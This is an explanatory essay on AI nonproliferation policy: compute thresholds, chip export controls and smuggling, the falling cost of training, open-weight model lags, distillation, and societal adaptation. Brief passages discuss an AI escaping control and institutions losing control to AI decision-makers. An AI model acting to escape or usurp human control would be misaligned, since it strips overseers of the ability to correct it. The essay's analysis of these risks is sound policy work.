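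AI security calls for laboratories to use the kinds of refusals, filters and identity checks that OpenAI already applies to Astra. Governments would test the safeguards themselves, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. They would also presume developers partly responsible if someone used their models to cause great harm. The plan uses this liability instead of licences for developers, on the grounds that good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up. This part of the plan includes no requirements for chipmakers.

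The pillars correspond to three ways of getting a dangerous model: training one, obtaining someone else's weights, or using a model that someone else hosts. A group needs only one of these ways. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. Strict control of large clusters therefore doesn't stop someone who has downloaded the weights.

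*Superintelligence Strategy* is better known for a separate proposal for deterrence between great powers, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state raced to build an AI that could dominate the others or escape control, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with espionage and covert tampering and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. The paper argues that this threat already exists and discourages such a race. MAIM is meant to deter states that have plenty of chips, whereas nonproliferation limits the capabilities of groups that threats may not deter. Chip smuggling matters to both proposals, because deterrence becomes less reliable if reckless governments acquire large numbers of chips. But a government could adopt the three pillars without threatening to attack other states' data centres.

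### Why compute is the usual lever

Some arithmetic explains why so many proposals begin with chips. The size of a training run is the number of operations it takes. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a reasonable assumption. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. In that time one chip performs

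10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.

A frontier-scale training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, while a run of 10²⁴ needs about 290.

The larger cluster would be hard to hide. At $25,000 a chip, the price implied by two smuggling cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), its chips would cost about $3.6 billion. They would draw around 100 megawatts before cooling. The smaller cluster would cost about $7 million and fit into about 36 servers, which many universities and ordinary companies could house without attracting attention. Running the smaller cluster for longer wouldn't get around the limit, because its 290 chips would need about 137 years to complete the larger run.

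Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark performance. This supports the view that more compute generally produces better models, but it doesn't show that a particular dangerous capability will always require a large training run. As training methods improve, the same capability takes less compute to reach, so controls on large clusters restrict it only temporarily.

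### Licences, bans, treaties and a monopoly

A government could require a licence for training runs above a certain size, for the release of the resulting model, or for both. A national regulator would enforce this requirement with help from data centre and cloud companies, which can see when a customer occupies thousands of chips for months. A developer could evade it by moving abroad, by understating the size of the run, or by spreading the run over several clusters that are each too small to need monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or having internet providers look for the traffic that distributed training creates. Each measure would bring more harmless users under surveillance. A developer could also train a model just below the threshold and then let it reason for longer on each problem, which improves results without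 using more training compute.

A government can limit open weights more easily at a domestic company than worldwide. It can fine a developer for publishing them, but a single upload from anywhere would defeat the purpose. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. The publisher may also be outside the government's jurisdiction. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, mentions fears among Chinese developers that Washington will restrict or ban their open models. Such a ban could keep the models out of American products, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing them at home.

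Hendrycks and colleagues propose a narrow international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention isn't an encouraging precedent for enforcement, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

The United States placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time in its AI Diffusion framework of January 2025, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts. The framework also sorted countries into three tiers and gave eighteen close allies preferential access to chips. The Trump administration declined to enforce it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The underlying export laws remained, and the government relied on its export-control powers for its June 2026 order on Anthropic's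 models.

A treaty could extend restriction beyond one country's laws. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while the others renounced them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and accepted inspections. An AI treaty on that model would recognise a few frontier developers and promise everyone else the benefits. Barnett describes a stricter arrangement that would forbid everyone to train above a compute threshold, a form of halt. Its machinery would suit either version:

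- states move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres;
- they track chip production, so that new chips go only to those centres;
- devices on the hardware check that nobody is running a prohibited training job;
- governments restrict research that would make the threshold obsolete, and inspect one another.

Governments would enforce such a treaty against their own companies and one another, but they would also be the most serious evaders. A state might stockpile chips before the treaty took effect or refuse to open its military data centres. Even an honest state would have trouble proving that it had no hidden chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends starting early by tracking H100 resales and requiring large compute providers to report where their data centres are.

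Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that great powers would keep to a voluntary halt, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and because nobody could verify compliance. Barnett's plan addresses the problem of verification better than the problem of military demand. He classifies a refusal to allow inspections as reversible, since governments can change their minds, but the wide spread of chips as difficult to reverse. That is a reason to track chips now, even if no treaty is likely soon.

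The most restrictive option is a monopoly, in which a single project develops frontier AI and governments forbid all others. The international version is sometimes called a CERN for AI, after the European physics laboratory. It resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has instead recommended a national effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the national version because satellites would easily spot the site and China would not wait passively for the result. This objection is much weaker against a project that includes China. But members of a joint project could secretly run their own projects, using staff trained on the joint one.

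### American chip controls in late 2026

Of these instruments, only chip export controls have operated for years on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of the 2022 and 2023 controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The controls mainly target China, not the terrorists and pariah states that *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses.

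Nvidia's most powerful chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, cannot be exported to China. For the older H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched in January 2026 from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: buyers must follow screening procedures, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and exports to China may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use. Eligible chips also face a 25% tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

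In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. China was also restricting imports to help its own chipmakers, and Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. An H200 performs about as many operations a second as an H100, so those chips could supply four clusters of 145,000 chips each.

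Renting was a larger gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Its main parts, described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), require exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. Exporters also need a licence to send them to any data centre in the world that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.

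An H100 scores about 16,000 on that measure, which puts the threshold at roughly 750 chips. A tenant with 750 H100s could finish the 10²⁴ run in about 39 days but would need more than 50 years for the frontier run. The threshold thus permits modest commercial renting while catching any attempt to train at the frontier. A tenant can't avoid it by splitting the work over several sites that operate as one, because their chips count together, but might avoid it by setting up front companies. Exporters must therefore obtain evidence that the data centre has checked who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses, BIS will presume that the exporters know of a violation.

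The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited much of this renting, yet WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. BIS had also backed a bill to give it the authority it now claims to have. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so any legal challenge will probably come in early 2027.

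### How many chips get through

Smugglers usually obtain chips by falsifying paperwork rather than by breaking in and stealing them. On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore under false statements about who would use them. *5G CATS* (2026) describes the case and observes that investigators in such cases reconstruct the route from shipping and payment records months or years later, because the controls govern sales and don't verify where the chips end up.

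Epoch AI, a research organisation, has made the most thorough estimate of how much AI compute has been smuggled into China. Its researchers first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. As a check, they made a separate estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell. The combined median was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute.

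The wide interval is appropriate because two cases, neither yet proven, account for roughly nine tenths of the alleged chips. One concerns employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The Supermicro case alone involves about 141,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for a frontier cluster, although the indictment explicitly traces only about a fifth of the servers by value to China. Epoch AI's researchers also had to guess what share of smuggling is discovered, and based their figure of 25% partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

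Other studies reach similar totals but are not fully independent. Epoch AI used a method for counting dealers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 also builds on CNAS's work. CNAS (2025) found more direct evidence in online shops, where 132 Chinese listings for controlled chips implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Customs records provide an outside check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

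Chinese companies can also rent chips remotely. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Diversion and rental can involve the same company. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of diverting chips, also rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia.

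The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical "fingerprints" in the weights of leading Chinese open models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. If the finding is right, the ban on Blackwell sales did not stop those developers from using the chips. The fingerprints don't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, which most people then thought the rules allowed.

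China remains far behind in quantity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Domestic production adds little so far. Feith's piece for the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. The gap depends heavily on export policy. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China if no chips crossed the border, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unrestricted.

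Even so, China has enough chips for a frontier run. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have* puts the country's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips, including smuggled and rented ones, and 2.8 million by estimating what its AI industry needs. Either figure is more than eighteen times the 145,000 in the sum above. The controls therefore limit how many such runs Chinese companies can do, how many experiments they can try beforehand and how many customers they can serve afterwards. The president of the Chinese internet company Tencent said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". But these limits only slow a large state down and don't keep it from frontier development. The controls look much stronger against a terrorist group, since no such group could quietly assemble even a tenth of a frontier cluster.

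### Is a chip like uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Critics reply that AI is mostly knowledge, which spreads in ways that uranium cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the expertise needed to build capable models is already widespread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that pressure on one part of the supply chain leads buyers to turn to smuggling, rented compute or larger numbers of weaker chips. Supporters of restrictions usually answer that expertise isn't enough, because advanced chips are also a bottleneck.

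The supply of high-end AI chips is a physical bottleneck. A small number of factories make nearly all of them, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Uranium ore is easier to obtain than these chips, although enriching it is hard. Uranium is easier to control in one respect, because physics fixes the minimum amount needed for a bomb, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

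The comparison with nuclear materials fails most badly because models can be copied. A state that gives up its enriched uranium no longer has it, and inspectors can weigh what it hands over. When South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, international inspectors could check its account against the remaining material. Barnett argues that it may be impossible for a government to prove it has given up a model, because even if it deletes the weights, it cannot show that no copy exists. Controls on chips restrict who can make a frontier model much more than who can possess one.

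Controls on general-purpose chips also burden far more legitimate business than controls on weapons-grade uranium. Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to around 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so a treaty can allow one and ban the other based on enrichment. But the same H100 chip can train a frontier model or recommend videos, so the November rule has to distinguish these uses by purpose, and it exempts chips that only run commercial recommendation systems.

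This also makes verification harder. Satellites can spot a large data centre, as they can an enrichment plant, but they can't show what its chips are doing. Inspectors would need a way to distinguish permitted work from prohibited training without learning commercial or military secrets. According to Barnett, rivals who don't trust any such method may have to switch the chips off and let one another's inspectors confirm it, which would also end any useful work the chips were doing.

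Restrictions are much easier to enforce when the states involved want the same thing. Though enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other states, and after 1991 the United States paid to secure nuclear material in Russia. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will guard its chips against terrorists for similar reasons of self-preservation, but present policy gives it a reason to do the opposite. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so the United States has to enforce its rules from outside the country, against buyers whose government has little reason to stop them.

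## How long can restriction keep a capability scarce?

Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI is already like this. A task that at first requires a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

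### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

One of the two policy targets Toner distinguishes is the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can do at the time, which is what matters to people worried about AI takeover. The price of a record-breaking model keeps rising, so few companies can compete. A regulator can find them by watching the biggest clusters, and can raise its compute threshold as the record rises. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, adds that officials can use the size of a training run to judge, before release, which models might be dangerous.

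A fixed-capability target is one particular ability, such as guiding a novice through making smallpox. The ability stays just as dangerous after more advanced models appear, but it gets cheaper to reproduce. A compute threshold that catches the first model with the ability will miss a later one that needs a tenth of the compute. The regulator then has to keep lowering the threshold until it covers universities and ordinary companies, and finally people with a few chips at home. Toner puts AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure in this category because a model can be good enough for a terrorist without being the best available.

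Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, to prepare. She does not conclude that governments should let everything spread at once. She thinks developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, as developers already do when they keep new frontier models private. Researchers can also lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts earlier. Her example is the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make bioweapons. In April 2025, she judged that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun.

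She finds that many advocates of nonproliferation want only a delay of a year or two, so they disagree with her mostly about how long restriction can delay the spread of a capability.

### How fast the cost falls

Suppose it costs C to train a model with some capability when the capability first appears, and the cost then falls by a factor g every year. After t years the cost is C/gᵗ. If c is the price at which the capability becomes widely affordable, the wait is

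t = ln(C/c) / ln(g).

For a capability that costs $100 million at first, the formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Years until it costs $1 million | Years until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

A training run that needs 145,000 H100 chips today would need fewer than 600 after five years if the number required fell by a factor of 3 each year, or after only two years if it fell by a factor of 16 each year.

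The rate of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predict the next word in two standard bodies of text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold each year. The 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so by this estimate alone, a thousandfold fall could take anywhere from about 4 to 12 years.

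A rate of 6 fits newer work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

The rates of 16 and 60 come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. Across the levels, the median yearly fall in the compute needed was 16-fold, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was nearly 60-fold. Results for single levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold,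 which suggests that a few unusual models can greatly change any one line. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In the formula, that interval corresponds to a wait of 1.3 to 10 years.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's analysis includes later training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step, and measures how quickly followers catch up. A follower already knows that the goal is reachable and may be able to learn from the leader's model. MIRI's analysis also has biases that exaggerate the fall in the compute required. Developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some compute from training to use, which a count of training compute leaves out.

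A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author removed them, the median stayed at 16× per year and the average was 44×, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, but agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up and predicted a roughly thirteenfold fall over the next year for one benchmark score.

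Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. That seems a sensible middle value, and it puts the thousandfold fall about three years away. But its author admits that the guess might change from one day to the next. One of the underlying estimates assumed that all developers had equally good software at any one time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

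The formula also assumes that g stays constant as the cost falls, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If efficiency gains grow with scale, a group with a small cluster gets much less out of the same ideas than a frontier company does, and the cost would fall more slowly as it approached $100,000. The experiments stopped around five orders of magnitude below frontier scale, though, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues.

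Cheaper hardware, by contrast, shortens the wait. If chips delivered 40% more computation per dollar each year, a rate of 3 would rise to 4.2, and the wait would fall from 6.3 years to 4.8.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Someone who can't yet afford to train a model with a given capability may only have to wait until a richer company publishes the weights of one. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, took about 10²⁵ operations to train. That is about 2,800 H100s running for 100 days, which a medium-sized company could manage but a terrorist group could not. Because companies publish weights, the wait has been months rather than years.

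In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test was lenient, because it counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months.

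*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, looked only at hacking and reported a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also tested both on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a different closed model from seven months earlier, which was not at the frontier for hacking even then, so the four-to-seven-month range somewhat understates V4-Pro's lag.

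AISI's network had no active defenders, and its testers did not try to get the most out of the open models. AISI's counterpart in the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got similar results. It found that GLM-5.2 was comparable at hacking to a closed model from four months earlier, and comparable in overall ability to one from six months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result from October 2026, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The figures so far do not show a clear trend:

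| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The general index probably understates the gap. It leaves out unreleased models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers cannot prepare for. According to *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. That correction may be too large, because private testers often use outside hosting companies, some of which may serve degraded versions of open models. Scores can also overstate how useful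 a model is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

A more basic problem is that all these lags measure how long open models took to match past closed models, not how long they will take to match today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, the level of a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. AISI likewise warned that its result does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded.

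Whether open models have started to close that gap depends on the test. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. In its full assessment, CAISI rated it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, in which Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of exploit development. Open models may be close behind at finding flaws but much further behind at turning them into working attacks, in which case the adaptation buffer for hacking differs between the two skills.

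### How capabilities spread

Developers catch up partly by copying methods. Researchers publish, change employers and talk to one another, and rivals can learn from an announcement alone that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies also followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. But a follower who knows the method still has to pay for the training run and wait for it to finish, while the leader moves ahead. The final run may not be the largest expense, since the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final runs.

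Followers can save some of that expense through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model on its answers, so that they don't have to discover good solutions themselves. DeepSeek's R1, for example, scored 79.8% on a test based on a mathematics competition. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%, which suggests that a model's size limits how much it can learn this way.

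Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of distilling Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to extract its reasoning. Researchers at Graphistry, one of the two security companies that praised GLM-5.2, suggested that the model was illegally distilled from two American models. This remains unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

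Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, so some gap should remain. Distilled models may also do well on benchmarks but worse on other tasks, and their developers probably still need large-scale training by trial and error to make them reason well across many tasks.

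Someone who steals the weights can skip all of this. The measured lags would not reflect the theft, because a thief has no reason to submit a stolen model to a benchmark.

Open release depends on the choices of a few companies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but Meta released its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only as a hosted service. Baidu, a Chinese company, moved from closed models to open ones after DeepSeek's success. A few more decisions like these could lengthen or shorten the lag between closed and open models without any change in technology.

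### Would a strict regime buy more time?

Supporters of nonproliferation can fairly object that these lags come from a period when companies were free to publish weights and much of the world could query the best American models. If governments stopped both and laboratories prevented theft, a small group would have to train its own model. It would then wait the years given by the cost formula, not the months in the table of lags. The restrictions might also slow the fall in cost. If cost fell by a factor of 3 each year instead of 16, a $100 million capability would take 6.3 years to reach $100,000 instead of 2.5.

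Epoch AI's newsletter notes that distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so developers can hinder it by reserving their best models for selected customers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse most requests for exploits, which leaves rivals with few examples to copy. If so, safeguards on hosted models already slow the spread of this skill, though they are mainly meant to stop misuse by customers.

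Limits on chips may also slow a follower's own discoveries. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by a University of Chicago team and published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Progress also seems to depend on very few ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Keeping the next such idea secret could delay followers by years, but these two are already public.

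Evidence also suggests that costs would keep falling under a strict regime. The threefold yearly rate comes from 2012 to 2023, mostly before anyone could distil a modern chatbot, and some later studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found rapid gains. Researchers published much more freely in those years, so secrecy might slow progress below that rate, but the AlphaFold case suggests that it would not stop determined teams from working out the methods themselves. Kembery describes a further difficulty, a "slipstream effect": if frontier models help to automate AI research, this may also lead to ways of reaching dangerous capabilities with less compute. A regime that lets a few permitted developers advance quickly could therefore make older capabilities cheaper for everyone else, unless those developers keep the methods secret.

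A strict regime would also have to cover China, because Chinese companies, which an American ban would not reach, develop many of the leading open-weight models. Epoch AI expects chip export controls to make it hard for these companies to narrow the gap with American ones over the next two or three years, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening. New capabilities now reach small groups within months. A regime that included China could probably extend that to a few years, but the falling cost of training makes it very unlikely that any regime could keep a capability from them indefinitely.

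### Running a model still takes compute

Even after the weights have spread, someone has to pay to run the model, but the cost is hardly an obstacle to a single attack. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Compute matters much more to someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once, whether to attack many targets or to automate research. Ten thousand such attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460,000, and finishing them quickly would take many chips. Chip controls can therefore limit the scale of misuse even after they have failed to keep a capability out of an attacker's hands. This protection also weakens with time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance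 within a year or less, so attackers can run steadily more capable models on the hardware they already have.

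## Can defences be ready before a capability spreads?

If restriction can keep a capability scarce for only months or a few years, the value of restriction depends on how much defenders get done in that time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for planning that work. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking its spread as given. Chip controls, staged release and refusal training fall outside this definition because they change what systems can do or who has them. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate.

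### From capability to harm

The framework has five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, the use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation can intervene before each of the last three steps:

- avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for example by denying people something they need for it or by threatening punishment;
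- defence makes the use less likely to succeed;
- remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. The company can make staff contact details hard to find (avoidance). It can let only a few people open sensitive files, and require a colleague's approval each time (defence). It can also keep misleading documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy).

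Bernardi and colleagues work through three larger cases:

| | Election manipulation | Attack on critical infrastructure | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful use** | Someone makes fake media to mislead voters | A terrorist group uses AI to hack a power grid or hospital | Institutions hand over more and more decisions because AI seems cheaper or better |
| **Avoidance** | Criminalise interference; make social media users prove they are human | Prosecute across borders; detect intrusions early | Limit automation in high-stakes fields until systems have proved trustworthy |
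| **Defence** | Verify the origin of genuine footage; teach voters to spot fakes | Use AI to find and patch flaws; share information on threats | Require human approval; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers |
| **Remedy** | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the election | Keep backup power; rehearse repairs; compensate victims | Remove harmful AI systems from their roles; share reports of incidents |

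Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations, without claiming that they would work well. The last column is the least convincing because its remedy assumes that a government can still remove an AI system from a powerful role, which a serious loss of control would put in doubt. Human approval may not help much either if people can no longer follow the system's work, a problem they also raise.

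Adaptation also has to be repeated as capabilities change. Each time, society must identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. They note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, which is far longer than any plausible head start in AI.

### The balance between attack and defence

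Whether a head start is long enough depends partly on the attack–defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability. A model that finds software flaws helps both sides. Defenders usually have the source code, can search it before releasing the software and can protect millions of users with one fix. But attackers can choose when to attack and may need only one flaw that defenders missed.

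Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one that remains. If the defenders fix 95 of them, the attacker still has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one of the other five. If they fix 99, the chance falls to 20%. The example overstates the risk to well-built systems, where an attacker often needs to combine several flaws, but it shows why fixing most of them may not be enough.

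The balance between offence and defence depends partly on who gets a technology first. Bernardi and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments encourage AI companies to give defenders access to their systems. If defenders could use the best models to find and fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them with widely available ones, the balance would shift towards defence. In 2026, Anthropic tried giving defenders this kind of access on a large scale.

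### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

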